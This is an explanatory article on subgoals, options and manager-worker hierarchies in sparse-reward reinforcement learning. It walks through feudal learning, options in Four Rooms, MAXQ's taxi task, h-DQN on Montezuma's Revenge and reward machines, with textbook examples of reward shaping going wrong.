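# Subgoals and options in sparse-reward reinforcement learning: how hierarchies divide long tasks, how they fail, and how much they help

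## Why rare rewards make long tasks hard, and what a subgoal changes

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. Hierarchical reinforcement learning methods split the agent into levels. In the usual two-level design, a high-level policy, the manager, picks a subgoal, which is a situation on the way to the final aim. A low-level policy, the worker, then spends the next stretch of time trying to reach it. A flat agent has no levels and picks one basic action at every step. The main argument for adding levels is that flat agents do badly on long tasks with rare rewards.

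For example, a robot in a second-floor office has to get to the loading bay at the far end of the ground floor. At every time step the robot is in some state s, which covers its position, its joint angles and which doors are open. It picks an action a, here a command to its motors, and the environment returns a reward r and a new state s′. A policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. The task reward is the reward that defines the task, which for the robot might be 1 on arrival at the loading bay and 0 at every other step. An episode is one attempt, which starts in the office and ends at the loading bay or at a time limit.

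The agent tries to maximise the return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. An agent with γ close to zero is short-sighted, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, and one with γ close to one gives distant rewards nearly full weight. A value function gives the return to expect from each state under a given policy. Its close relative, the action-value function Q(s, a), gives the return to expect after taking action a in state s. An agent with accurate Q-values only has to pick the action with the highest one, so much of reinforcement learning comes down to correcting estimates of Q. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical methods, name Q-learning as probably the most used algorithm for the purpose. After each step it makes this change:

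Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The bracketed term is the gap between the old estimate and one based on slightly more information, which adds the reward just received to the discounted estimate for the best next action. The learning rate α sets how much of that gap each update closes.

A reward is sparse when it is zero at almost every step. (Some researchers instead give a reward of −1 per step until the agent succeeds, which has much the same effect because all failed attempts of the same length get the same total reward.) If all estimates start at zero and r is zero, the bracket in the update rule is also zero, and the agent learns nothing from the step. Klissarov and colleagues separate two problems here. The agent has to come across the reward at all (exploration), and then it has to work out which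 of its many earlier choices led to it (credit assignment).

### Finding the reward

In the combination lock problem, an agent must make, say, 20 correct binary choices in a row to open a lock. A wrong choice ends the attempt, and the agent is rewarded only if the lock opens. An agent that knows nothing picks at random, so it succeeds with probability 1 in 2²⁰ and needs 1,048,576 attempts on average. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces the problem back to Koenig and Simmons and explains why the agent learns nothing from failed attempts: every Q-value stays at zero until the agent first completes the correct sequence. The most common exploration method is to follow the current estimates most of the time and occasionally act at random. It works tolerably on problems that consist of a single decision. On a lock of H steps, according to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and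 Interactive Decision Making* (2023), it needs a number of episodes that grows like 2 to the power H, so each extra choice doubles that number.

Real tasks are rarely as unforgiving as the lock. A robot that takes a wrong turn, for example, can usually turn back. But the lock is more realistic than it looks. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) used a chain of the same design and found that the returns an agent sees at the start of learning are distributed much as they are in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game notorious for its hard-to-find rewards.

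Suppose the agent is rewarded for reaching subgoals at choices 5, 10, 15 and 20, the last being the opening itself. Random search finds the first five choices in 32 attempts on average. The agent then repeats what it has learned and searches only for the next five, which takes another 32. The total is 4 × 32 = 128 attempts, about 8,000 times fewer than without subgoals, because the attempts for each group of five choices are added rather than multiplied. With k evenly spaced subgoals, the average number of attempts changes from 2^H to k × 2^(H/k).

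That figure holds only if the agent knows the subgoals in advance, earns a reward for reaching each one, and retains each stretch once it has learned it. Most later research on hierarchies is in effect about one of these conditions, and meeting any of them has drawbacks. Klissarov and colleagues warn that an agent that has to discover its own subgoals can need more data and computation to do so than a flat agent would need to solve the task directly. Rewarding the agent for reaching subgoals can also change what it is trying to do.

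Retention is the easiest condition to overlook. *First return, then explore* (2020) attributes the failures of earlier exploration methods to agents that forget how to return to promising states ("detachment") or whose own random exploration diverts them on the way there ("derailment"). The lock shows how much derailment can matter. Suppose the agent has learned the first 15 choices but still acts at random one time in ten, and so errs one time in twenty. It gets through the known part in only 46% of attempts, so the search for the last five choices takes about 69 attempts instead of 32. If the known part were 100 choices long, the agent would get through it about once in 170 attempts.

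### Carrying the reward back

After the lock opens for the first time, the update rule above raises only the estimate for the final choice, because only that choice led directly to the reward. The second success also raises the estimate for the second-to-last choice, because that estimate is updated from the one after it. If the agent updates its estimates in the order it acts, it has to open the lock 20 times before the first choice looks better than its alternative. Dietterich (2008), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, saw this as the basic weakness of flat methods, because the path from start to goal is very long and its length determines the time needed to learn.

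One remedy needs no hierarchy. An n-step return is a learning target that adds up n real rewards before it relies on an estimate of the rest:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ max Q(sₙ, a)

Here sₙ is the state after n steps. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) points out that a single reward now directly affects the values of the n choices before it. With n = 5, the reward's effect reaches the start of the lock after four successes. The drawback is that the n rewards depend on what the agent did during those steps, including its mistakes.

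The other remedy is to make fewer decisions. The effective horizon is the number of decisions over which learning has to carry reward back. It is usually estimated as 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, as in *POMRL* (2022), a paper on planning with learned models. At a discount of 0.99 per step, that gives 100 steps. A manager that decides once every 10 steps discounts by 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, per decision, so its effective horizon is about 10 decisions, which still span about 100 steps. If the loading bay is 400 steps away, a reward of 1 there has a discounted value of about 0.018 at the start for both the manager and a flat agent. But learning has to carry that reward back over only 40 decisions for the manager, compared with 400 for the flat agent.

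Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, calculated exactly how much computation intermediate rewards save when no exploration is needed. They assumed a fully known map and a procedure that updates the value of every state at once, in repeated sweeps. In a maze of 16 squares whose exit is 8 steps from the start, a reward only at the exit means that 8 sweeps are needed to find a policy that gets there. With rewards at two checkpoints along the way, 3 sweeps are enough, because value only has to spread across the longest gap between rewarded states. The checkpoints are one-way, meaning that the agent can pass each only once per episode, and every route to the exit goes through them in the same order.

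*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) describes two ways to shorten the horizon. N-step returns shorten it when an agent learns values, and a hierarchical policy shortens it when the agent learns how to act. When a hierarchical agent beats a flat agent that lacks n-step returns, part of its lead may therefore come from a shorter horizon for learning values, which n-step returns could also have given the flat agent.

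### A manager and a worker cross a building

The robot's manager might look at the state and pick "the office door". The worker then issues the motor commands for the next 80 or so steps and receives a subgoal reward of 1 when the robot reaches the door. The manager next picks "the top of the stairs", then "the bottom of the stairs", "the double doors" and finally "the loading bay". This splits a 400-step problem into five decisions for the manager, which learns from task rewards of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and five problems of about 80 steps each for the worker. The terms "manager" and "worker" go back to feudal reinforcement learning, a design of the early 1990s. In the related options framework, the high-level policy chooses among multi-step behaviours, each with its own rule for stopping.

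The worker can use a single goal-conditioned policy, which takes a goal as an extra input and chooses actions to reach it, for every door and staircase. What it learns about rolling down a corridor towards one door then helps it reach the next. Its own reward is still sparse, though, because 80 random motor commands will rarely end at the top of the stairs.

Hindsight relabeling eases this problem by storing a failed attempt as if the place the agent reached had been the goal. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the idea with a hockey shot that misses the net on the right but would have scored had the net been further to the right. The paper tests the method on a string of n bits, where each action flips one bit and the agent receives a reward of −1 per step until the string matches a random target. A standard deep Q-learning agent solved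 the problem only up to 13 bits. With relabeling, it solved the problem with 50 bits, which have about 10¹⁵ possible strings. The method needs a learning algorithm that can use data gathered while pursuing a different goal, and a way to find a goal that any given state satisfies.

If the robot sets out for the stairs but ends up beside the photocopier, the failed trip is counted as a successful trip to the photocopier. This is useful training for the worker, which may have to go there later, but it gives the manager no information about whether the photocopier is on the way to the loading bay.

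### When an added reward changes the task

A subgoal reward is added to the task's own reward, and the behaviour that maximises the total can differ from the behaviour that is best for the task. Suppose a single flat agent receives 1 for every arrival at the top of the stairs, as well as 1 for reaching the loading bay. Its best plan is to step off the landing and back on forever. With a discount of 0.99, this is worth about 50 from the first arrival, while finishing the job is worth at most 1. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm on a similar case, in which they rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

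Zhai and colleagues measured both the gain and the damage in a small game of Pacman, where winning paid 10 and losing cost 10. They trained Q-learning agents with different added rewards and recorded the share of games won:

| Added reward | After 1,000 episodes | After 2,500 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 96.0% |
| 1 per food pellet | 78.0% | 98.4% |
| 10 per food pellet | 93.6% | 97.9% |
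| 1 per pellet and 1 per step survived | 2.5% | 12.9% |

Pellet rewards sped up learning but hardly changed the agent's final performance. With the survival reward, Pacman learned to dodge the ghost, ignored the food and was eventually caught. Pacman can eat each pellet only once, but it can keep collecting the survival reward without finishing the task. One-way subgoals, such as eating a pellet, can also mislead the agent. Zhai and colleagues show that when several routes lead to the goal, an agent that heads for the nearest rewarded subgoal may miss the shortest route.

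There is a form of added reward that cannot change which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, assign every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and pay the agent the discounted change in potential at each step:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole episode, the intermediate terms in the discounted sum of these added rewards cancel. If the end state has potential zero, only −Φ of the starting state remains, whatever the agent does. Similarly, the optimal Q-value of every action in a state s drops by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions doesn't change. The trick of stepping on and off the landing no longer works. If the top of the stairs has potential 1 and the floor around it 0, stepping on adds 0.99 and stepping off one step later adds −1, which discounts to −0.99, so the round trip adds zero. Ng and colleagues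 also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, no other form of added reward based on states and actions has the same guarantee.

Subgoals fit into this scheme. Ng and colleagues used a grid in which the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, with a potential that rose by a fifth of the estimated trip length with each flag. The guarantee covers only which behaviour is best in the end, not how long learning takes. Wiewiora (2011) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for Q-learning, these added rewards have the same effect as starting the Q-values at Φ, and a poor choice of starting values can greatly slow the search for a goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that relabeling worked better on their robot-arm tasks with a plain success-or-failure reward than with the more informative added rewards they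 tried.

In most two-level designs, the theorem's guarantee does not cover the worker anyway, because the worker learns only from the subgoal reward and never receives the task reward. Its best behaviour is therefore whatever reaches the subgoal. For example, a robot rewarded only for reaching the bottom of the stairs can get the full reward by falling down them.

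## Two early designs: managers that set tasks, and reusable multi-step actions, 1992 to 1999

In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1992), Dayan and Hinton built a system with several levels of managers, each a table of Q-values. Each manager sets tasks for the level below and, by design, rewards that level only for carrying them out. Only the lowest level moves the agent. The name refers to a feudal estate, where a lord has complete power over his vassals and answers to a lord above him. The options framework, which followed later in the decade, instead gives the agent a menu of multi-step behaviours to choose from.

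### A maze with a manager for every region

Dayan and Hinton explain their system with a maze of 8 by 8 squares that contains a U-shaped barrier and a goal in an unknown place. Level 0 treats the whole maze as one region. Level 1 divides it into four quarters, level 2 divides each quarter into four blocks, and level 3 divides each block into four squares. Every region larger than a single square has its own manager, which makes 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 managers.

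A manager has up to five commands. North, south, east and west tell the level below to move the agent into the neighbouring region in that direction. The fifth, written *, tells the level below to search for the goal inside the agent's current region. The top manager always works under the * command, because the maze as a whole has no neighbours. The managers of the blocks choose only compass moves, because a single square has nothing inside it to search.

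If the agent is in the north-west quarter and the top manager picks "south", the quarter's manager has to get the agent into the south-west quarter. It looks up which of its four blocks the agent is in and picks a command for that block's manager, perhaps "south" again. The block's manager looks up the agent's exact square and picks a one-square move, perhaps west to get round the barrier. The agent then makes that move. The quarter's manager chooses again only when the agent enters a different block, and the top manager only when the agent enters a different quarter.

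Each manager's Q-values depend on which of its four sub-regions the agent is in and on the command from above. They estimate the length of the remaining path at that manager's scale. One step by the agent can lead to updates at several levels, but a manager updates its estimates only if the agent has changed region at that manager's scale and all the levels below did what their commands required. In Dayan and Hinton's words, managers should learn only from "the fruits of the honest labour of sub-managers". Reaching the right sub-region by accident doesn't show what the command will achieve next time. Some commands are impossible to fulfil, such as * in a region that doesn't contain the goal, so the system also needs a time limit.

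### Reward hiding and information hiding

Under the rule of reward hiding, a manager rewards the level below for carrying out its command, whether or not the result helps the manager with its own task. Suppose a block's manager receives the command "south". If the agent drifts east and finds the goal, the block's manager gets no reward. If the agent goes south and ends up in a dead end, the block's manager still gets its reward.

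This is useful when task rewards are rare. The lower levels can learn to move well between regions before the agent has ever found the goal, because their rewards don't depend on finding it. They also keep learning while the managers above them are still choosing tasks badly.

By design, the same rule rewards the worker for reaching its subgoal whether or not that helps with the task, and ignores any harm done on the way that the command didn't mention. Only the managers above can correct for this, and only by choosing different commands. If sending the office robot to "the bottom of the stairs" keeps ending in a fall, its manager can learn to stop choosing that subgoal, but it can't command a careful descent unless the designer has made that a separate command. This problem doesn't show up in the maze, because an agent can do little damage by moving from one square to the next.

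The other rule is information hiding. A manager receives the agent's position only at the scale of its own decisions. It isn't told what task the level above its own manager is working on, or how the level below carried out its commands. It needs to be told only whether those commands succeeded and at what cost. Each manager therefore has few situations to learn about. The top manager distinguishes four positions, compared with 64 for a flat agent.

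Dayan and Hinton acknowledge that a sub-manager could sometimes take a shortcut if it were told the purpose of its command. The more serious drawback is that a manager may have too little information to choose well. If a barrier cuts through the north-west quarter, the way south may be short from one side of it and long from the other. The top manager is told only that the agent is in the north-west quarter, so it has a single estimate for both sides. Dayan and Hinton warn that this can make a problem insoluble. Dietterich later wrote that the feudal algorithm does not converge to any well-defined optimal policy. He got better results on the same task with MAXQ, in which each level also takes account of the penalties that the levels below it expect.

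### Slower at first, then faster

Dayan and Hinton compared their system with one-step Q-learning in a larger maze of 32 by 32 squares. They measured how many steps the agent needed to reach the goal during learning, averaged over all starting positions. The feudal system was slower at first and much faster later. When they moved the goal, the feudal system was again slow at first, as it kept searching in the old place, but then it explored efficiently because its lower levels had already learned to move around the maze.

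The hierarchy is at a disadvantage early on because it wastes actions. The lower levels rarely do what the commands require at this stage, so the managers above them seldom update. The managers also have to learn not to give impossible commands, and they have more to learn overall. Dividing a 32-by-32 maze in the same way down to single squares gives the managers 28,900 Q-values in total, compared with 4,096 for a flat agent. Many of those values concern moves that the current task never needs, such as going east from a quarter when the goal lies to the west. Dayan and Hinton therefore expected the design to be most useful where tasks change.

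They attribute the later gain to exploration. Once the top manager has learned which part of the maze probably contains the goal, it can send the agent straight there without a detailed search on the way. In tests on mazes of different sizes, the feudal system appeared to overtake the flat agent sooner when the task was more complex.

The final routes were mostly correct, with errors on one side of the barrier. Because of where the borders between regions happened to run, the agent had learned to go north from one square although going south was better.

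The evidence is thin by current standards. Dayan and Hinton made little effort to tune the learning parameters and advise interpreting the results with caution. Their flat agent also used one-step updates instead of n-step returns, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the hierarchical agent's advantage required a hierarchy.

### Aiming at landmarks

Kaelbling, in *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains* (1993), pointed to another weakness of feudal managers, which hand over control until the level below has finished. This works when every move has its intended effect. When moves sometimes go wrong, the agent may end up somewhere that makes its current command pointless and keep following it.

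Kaelbling's alternative, HDG, uses a set of landmarks spread over the map. Each state belongs to the region of its nearest landmark, and the designer specifies which landmarks are neighbours. If the agent is in the same region as the goal, it heads straight for the goal. Otherwise it finds the shortest route from landmark to landmark, takes one step towards the next landmark, and recalculates the route. It rarely passes through a landmark, because it aims for a new one as soon as it enters a new region. Kaelbling (1996), in *Hierarchical Distance to Goal*, compares this to navigation in a harbour, where a steering error does no lasting harm because the navigator keeps choosing a new point to aim for.

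HDG learns the expected number of steps from a state s to a goal g if the agent starts with action a. The goal is an input to the estimate, as in today's goal-conditioned policies. After each step, the agent updates its estimates for all the goals it tracks in that region, whichever one it was heading for. Hindsight relabeling later used the same fact, that a step towards one place also provides information about how to reach others.

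Kaelbling tested the method on a grid where a move took the agent to the intended square only one time in five, and otherwise to one of that square's neighbours. A new goal appeared at random whenever the agent reached the old one. Compared with a version without landmarks, HDG reached more goals early on and ran over three times as fast, but its final performance was slightly worse, partly because aiming at landmarks takes the agent off the shortest path.

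### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, looked for the smallest change to ordinary reinforcement learning that would let an agent choose among multi-step behaviours. They called such a behaviour an option. It has three parts:

- The start set I contains the states in which the agent may begin the option.
- The policy π picks the basic actions while the option runs.
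- The termination function β gives the probability, between 0 and 1, that the option stops in each state the agent reaches.

For the office robot, an option "go to the office door" could have every position in the office as its start set and a policy that drives the robot towards the door. Its termination function would be 0 inside the office, and 1 at the door and everywhere outside. If β is instead the same in every state, say 0.1, the option lasts 10 steps on average and has no particular destination. Sutton and colleagues also allow an option's behaviour to depend on what has happened since it started, so it can stop after a fixed time. A basic action counts as an option that always stops after one step, so the agent can choose between single steps and longer behaviours.

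Standard reinforcement learning assumes a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action alone determine the probabilities of the next state and reward, and every action takes one time step. A semi-Markov decision process lets actions take varying amounts of time. Sutton and colleagues proved that a Markov decision process with a fixed set of options is a semi-Markov decision process, provided that the agent runs each option until it stops. A semi-Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the expected reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of where and when that action will end. The options serve as the actions, and their policies and termination functions, together with the original problem, determine the rest. Existing guarantees that planning and learning will converge therefore also apply to options.

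### The value of an option

Suppose the agent starts option o in state s and the option stops after k steps in state sₖ. If the agent chooses as well as it can from then on, the value of the option is

Q(s, o) = E [ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ max Q(sₖ, o′) ]

The terms from r₁ to rₖ are the task rewards that arrive while the option runs, each discounted according to its delay. The maximum in the last term is the value of the best option o′ that the agent may start in sₖ, and γᵏ discounts that value for the k steps the first option took. The number of steps k is random because the environment may be unpredictable and the option may stop by chance. The expectation E averages over all possible outcomes, including different values of k.

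An option's average duration is therefore not enough to calculate its value. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an option leads to a state worth 1, with no reward on the way. If the option takes 2 steps half the time and 20 steps the other half, its value is the average of 0.9² and 0.9²⁰, which is about 0.47. An option that always took 11 steps would have the same average duration but a value of only 0.31.

The agent can learn these values with almost the same rule as in ordinary Q-learning. When the option stops, it makes the change

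Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γᵏ max Q(sₖ, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

where r is the discounted total of the rewards that arrived during the option. The target has the same form as an n-step return. The difference is that the option's own stopping rule sets the number of steps. The option's mistakes also belong in the estimate, because the agent is valuing the whole option and not just its first action.

Options, like a manager's subgoals, do not change the discounted value of a distant reward, but they reduce the number of updates needed to propagate that value to earlier states.

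### Four Rooms

Sutton and colleagues illustrated this with Four Rooms, a small square grid that many later papers have reused. It has one room in each corner and a one-cell doorway between each pair of adjacent rooms. The agent can move up, down, left or right. A move succeeds two times in three and otherwise takes the agent in one of the other three directions. Each room has two doorway options, one for each exit, making eight in all. Each option takes the agent from anywhere in the room to its exit by a shortest path.

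The first test was one of planning, in which the agent already knows the map and the effects of every option. Planning proceeds in sweeps, each of which updates the value V of every cell at once:

V(s) ← max [ R(s, o) + Σ P(s′ | s, o) V(s′) ]

The maximum runs over the available options, and the sum runs over the states s′ where the option might stop. R is the expected discounted reward during the option. P combines the probability of stopping in s′ with the discount for the time taken. It is the sum over k of γᵏ times the probability that the option stops in s′ after exactly k steps.

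The goal was in one of the doorways, and every other cell started with a value of zero. With basic actions, each sweep moved value outwards by only one cell, because a basic action connects a cell only to its neighbours, so after two sweeps most of the building still had a value of zero. A doorway option connects every cell in a room directly to the doorway, so the first sweep with these options gave correct values to all the cells in the two rooms next to the goal, and the second did so for the rest of the building. Each sweep also took less computation, because the agent had two options to consider in each cell instead of four actions.

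Sutton and colleagues say this was a favourable case because some of the options end exactly at the goal. They then moved the goal to the middle of a room, where no doorway option ends. With both basic actions and doorway options, value spread cell by cell for two sweeps until it reached a doorway, then room by room from the third sweep on. By the fourth sweep the values were close to correct everywhere.

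Sutton and colleagues cite work by Hauskrecht and others showing that adding multi-step options can slow planning if the initial values are too high. In a grid like this one, the basic actions would then keep giving the highest values, because they discount the inflated values least. The long options would add calculations to every sweep without changing the result.

In the second test, the agent started in the top left corner and had to learn by trial and error. Agents with doorway options reached the goal much sooner than the flat agent, even in their first episode, because choosing exits at random takes an agent through the building far more quickly than choosing single steps at random. But when the goal was in the middle of a room, the agent with only doorway options ended up worse than the flat agent, since it could reach the goal only by happening to cross it on the way to a doorway.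 The agent with both doorway options and single steps avoided that problem, but its lead over the flat agent was smaller than when the goal was in a doorway.

These comparisons also favour the options because the doorway policies were already as good as possible before learning began, while the flat agent had to learn how to cross a room from scratch. The experiment shows how much good options help once an agent has them, but does not count the effort needed to get them.

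Sutton and colleagues also showed how an agent could learn the doorway policies. The designer gives each state where an option may stop a subgoal value g, here 1 for the intended doorway and 0 for any other way out of the room. The option's policy then learns to maximise

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ g(sₖ)

An agent that moved at random, in a building with no goal, learned accurate values for the doorway subgoals in this way. Unlike reward hiding, this formula includes the task rewards that arrive along the way. If the task penalized the robot for damage, an option trained like this would learn to take the stairs carefully, but a feudal worker would not. When the task gives no reward until the end, as with the robot going to the loading bay, the two methods are equivalent.

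### What each design needs in advance

| Design | What the high level picks | What the designer provides | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feudal learning | A command for the level below | The regions, the commands and a test of success for each | Which commands to give and how to carry them out |
| Landmarks | The next landmark to aim at | The landmarks, their regions and which ones are neighbours | Distances, and from them routes and actions |
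| Options, as first tested in Four Rooms | One behaviour from a menu | A start set, policy and termination function for each option | Which option to use in each state |

In its simplest two-level form, feudal learning has one worker that takes the command as an input. Kaelbling (1996), in *Feudal Q-learning*, notes that the designer fixes the commands and their rewards before learning starts, but both levels then learn at the same time. The designer needs to know how to recognise a subgoal, but not how to reach it. Dietterich points out that specifying tasks this way is difficult when a task can end in several states, because the designer has to guess how desirable each one is.

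Options can include behaviours with no destination, such as backing up one step and then moving five steps sideways. Dietterich counts this as an advantage, but adds that writing complete policies by hand can be difficult in real problems. A fixed set of options also limits what the agent can do, as the example with the goal in the middle of a room showed. Running each option to its end can be wasteful, although Sutton and colleagues proved that the agent does at least as well if it interrupts an option whenever switching to another looks better.

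The two designs overlap formally. Klissarov and colleagues describe hierarchical methods in terms of options and treat a goal as one possible label for an option. In those terms, a worker that can accept a thousand goals has a thousand options that share one policy, and each option stops when the agent reaches that option's goal.

None of these designs finds its own subgoals. Sutton and colleagues assumed the subgoals were given and left open where they should come from. Kaelbling saw that dividing the map well requires much of the knowledge an agent needs to act well. She suggested that the agent could revise the division as it learned, for example by deleting landmarks it rarely used and adding new ones in more useful places.

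## Subgoals written by the designer, 2000 to 2022

Many of the best-known results in hierarchical learning come from systems with subgoals written by their designers. The designers usually gave these systems other help too, which the flat agents used for comparison often lacked, so it is hard to tell how much of the success came from the hierarchy.

MAXQ, which Dietterich published in 2000, splits a task into subtasks much as a programmer splits a program into subroutines. In *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues built h-DQN, a two-level agent that learned part of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. In *Reward Machines* (2020), Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues developed their 2018 proposal to write the stages of a task as a small automaton.

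| System and task | What the designer supplied | What the flat agents had |
|---|---|---|
| MAXQ, Taxi | Four subtasks, when each one ends, which actions it may use and what it may ignore | The full state and the task reward |
| h-DQN, Montezuma's Revenge | An object detector, the position of the chosen object and a reward for reaching it | The screen and the game score |
| Reward machines, several tasks | The events to detect, the stages of the task and the rewards | The current stage and, in one version, the whole machine |

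### A taxi with four subtasks

In Dietterich's Taxi task, a passenger waits at one of four marked squares on a 5-by-5 grid and wants to go to one of the four. The taxi can move in four directions, pick up the passenger and put the passenger down. The reward is −1 for each action, 20 for a delivery, and −10 for trying to pick up or put down in the wrong situation. The task has 500 states.

Dietterich wrote four subtasks: doing the whole job, getting the passenger, delivering the passenger, and driving to a given place. The getting and delivering subtasks both use the driving subtask, which allows only the four moves, so the hierarchical agent is never penalized for trying to pick someone up on the way. The flat agent has to discover those penalties. A designer could have given the flat agent the same help by blocking the illegal actions.

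The hints about what to ignore mattered more. The driving subtask, for example, can ignore the passenger's position and destination. Flat Q-learning stores 3,000 values for this task, one for each action in each state. Because MAXQ keeps separate values for each subtask, it needs 14,000 without these hints, but only 632 with them.

Dietterich tested the agents on a harder version of the task, in which one move in five went astray and the passenger sometimes changed destination. With the hints, MAXQ took about 40,000 steps to reach the best performance its hierarchy allowed. Flat Q-learning took roughly twice as long to reach that level, but then surpassed it. Without the hints, MAXQ did better than the flat agent at first but took longer to converge. Dietterich tuned the learning settings separately for each agent, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain these differences.

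The hierarchy was still useful. A flat agent could not have used the hints about what to ignore, because its value estimate for a move towards the passenger includes the expected reward from the later delivery, which depends on the destination. MAXQ could use the designer's hints because it stores the values of the two stages separately.

The hints also have to be right. If the taxi can run out of fuel, with a penalty of 20, the driving subtask can no longer ignore the fuel level, because the penalty may come during a drive. Dietterich's solution requires the designer to also specify which subtask should account for which part of the reward.

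### The first room of Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through rooms with ladders, ropes and locked doors. To score at all in the first room, the explorer must climb down the ladders on the right, cross to the left past a skull and take a key, which is worth 100 points. Going back and opening a door with the key earns another 300. The whole sequence takes more than 200 actions, according to *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

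Random play earns almost nothing in Montezuma's Revenge because random moves tend to cancel out, and a fall or a collision with the skull ends the attempt. DQN, a deep-learning version of Q-learning, surpassed human players on many Atari games but scored 0 on this one. *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that DQN never reached a rewarding state while exploring. The best earlier system that Kulkarni and colleagues cite, Gorila, averaged 4.16 points, equivalent to one key every 24 games.

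The manager in h-DQN picks an object on the screen, such as a ladder, the key or a door. The worker receives the screen with that object's position marked, and earns a reward when the explorer reaches it. The manager learns from the game score. Kulkarni and colleagues built a custom object detector because finding objects without supervision was an unsolved problem. They first trained the worker for about 2.3 million steps on objects picked at random, then trained the manager and worker together for another 2 million. By the end, the agent earned around 400 points per episode, which is the value of the key and a door. This was a small part of the game, whose first level has 24 rooms according to *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

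The gap between 400 and 0 reflects several differences between the agents. h-DQN had a list of things worth reaching, their positions, a reward for reaching them, and a second level, all of which DQN lacked. The comparison had no control in which a flat agent received the same object positions and rewards. Kulkarni and colleagues also tested their method on a chain of six states, where every state could be a subgoal, so the designer didn't have to pick out useful ones. The method earned a reward of about 0.13 per episode, compared with 0.01 for Q-learning, but the Q-learning agent again received no subgoal rewards.

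Dilokthanakul, Pawlowski and colleagues (2017), in *Feature Control as Intrinsic Motivation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, ran this kind of control on their own hierarchical agent. Every 100 steps, the manager picked one of 32 features that the agent's neural network had learned to detect in the image. The worker earned a reward for changing that feature, mixed with the game's own reward. The agent did well on Montezuma's Revenge, but a flat agent given the same mix of rewards did about as well, so they concluded that the manager's decisions had not contributed significantly. The result shows that a large lead on this game can come from the added reward alone. We can't infer from it how a flat agent would have done with h-DQN's rewards, which were for reaching named objects rather than changing image features.

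A person can also supply the order of the subgoals. In *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa (2017) gave an agent a list of English instructions and a reward for completing them. The agent scored 3,500, while a standard agent without the instructions scored 0.

*Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* suggests how much it helps an agent to be told the order of its subgoals. It defined four subgoals for the first room: the bottom of the right-hand stair, the key, the stair again and the door. When an expert also indicated which subgoal came next, 81 of 100 runs learned the first three within 4 million frames, although almost half failed to finish learning the fourth. A re-implementation of h-DQN, which had to learn the order itself, got no reward until the researchers changed its training so that the worker began storing experience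 only after its first success. Even then, and with only the first two subgoals to learn, none of its runs mastered getting the key. The paper attributes this to the manager picking bad subgoals, which fills the worker's memory with useless attempts. The failure doesn't refute Kulkarni and colleagues' result, because the re-implementation detected success differently, but it suggests that their result depended on details of the design.

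### A task written as stages

A reward machine consists of stages, the events that move the agent from one stage to another, and the reward for each move. In one of Toro Icarte and colleagues' examples, an agent on an office grid has to deliver coffee without stepping on decorations. Getting the coffee moves the agent from the first stage to the second. Reaching the office in the second stage earns a reward of 1 and ends the task. Stepping on a decoration ends the task with no reward. The designer also writes a labelling function, which checks after each step whether any of these events has happened.

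Toro Icarte and colleagues gave the same machine to agents with and without a hierarchy. One flat agent just receives the current stage as an extra input. Another flat agent also reuses its experience: after each step, it computes the reward the same action would have earned in every other stage. If it reaches the office without coffee, it still learns how to get to the office, much as in hindsight relabeling. The hierarchical agent reuses experience too, but it has a separate option for each change of stage and a manager that picks among them.

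In the office grid, the hierarchical agent learned fastest at first but settled on worse routes than the flat agent with reuse. Both did better than the flat agent without reuse. The hierarchical agent's coffee option goes to the nearest coffee machine, even when another one would make the whole trip shorter. MAXQ can fall short in the same way because it solves each subtask separately from the rest of the task.

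The researchers also tested a simulated running robot. When it had to run back and forth between two points, the flat agent with reuse averaged 9 laps per episode and the hierarchical agent about 6, because the hierarchical agent's worker ran at full speed up to each turning point and overshot. The plain flat agent was no better than random after 30 million steps. When the robot had to run in one direction past four markers to a finish, the hierarchical agent did best, finishing in under 90 steps. The flat agent with reuse was unreliable and took 120 steps in some runs. Reaching each marker quickly is close to the best way to finish this course quickly, so dividing the task lost almost no speed.

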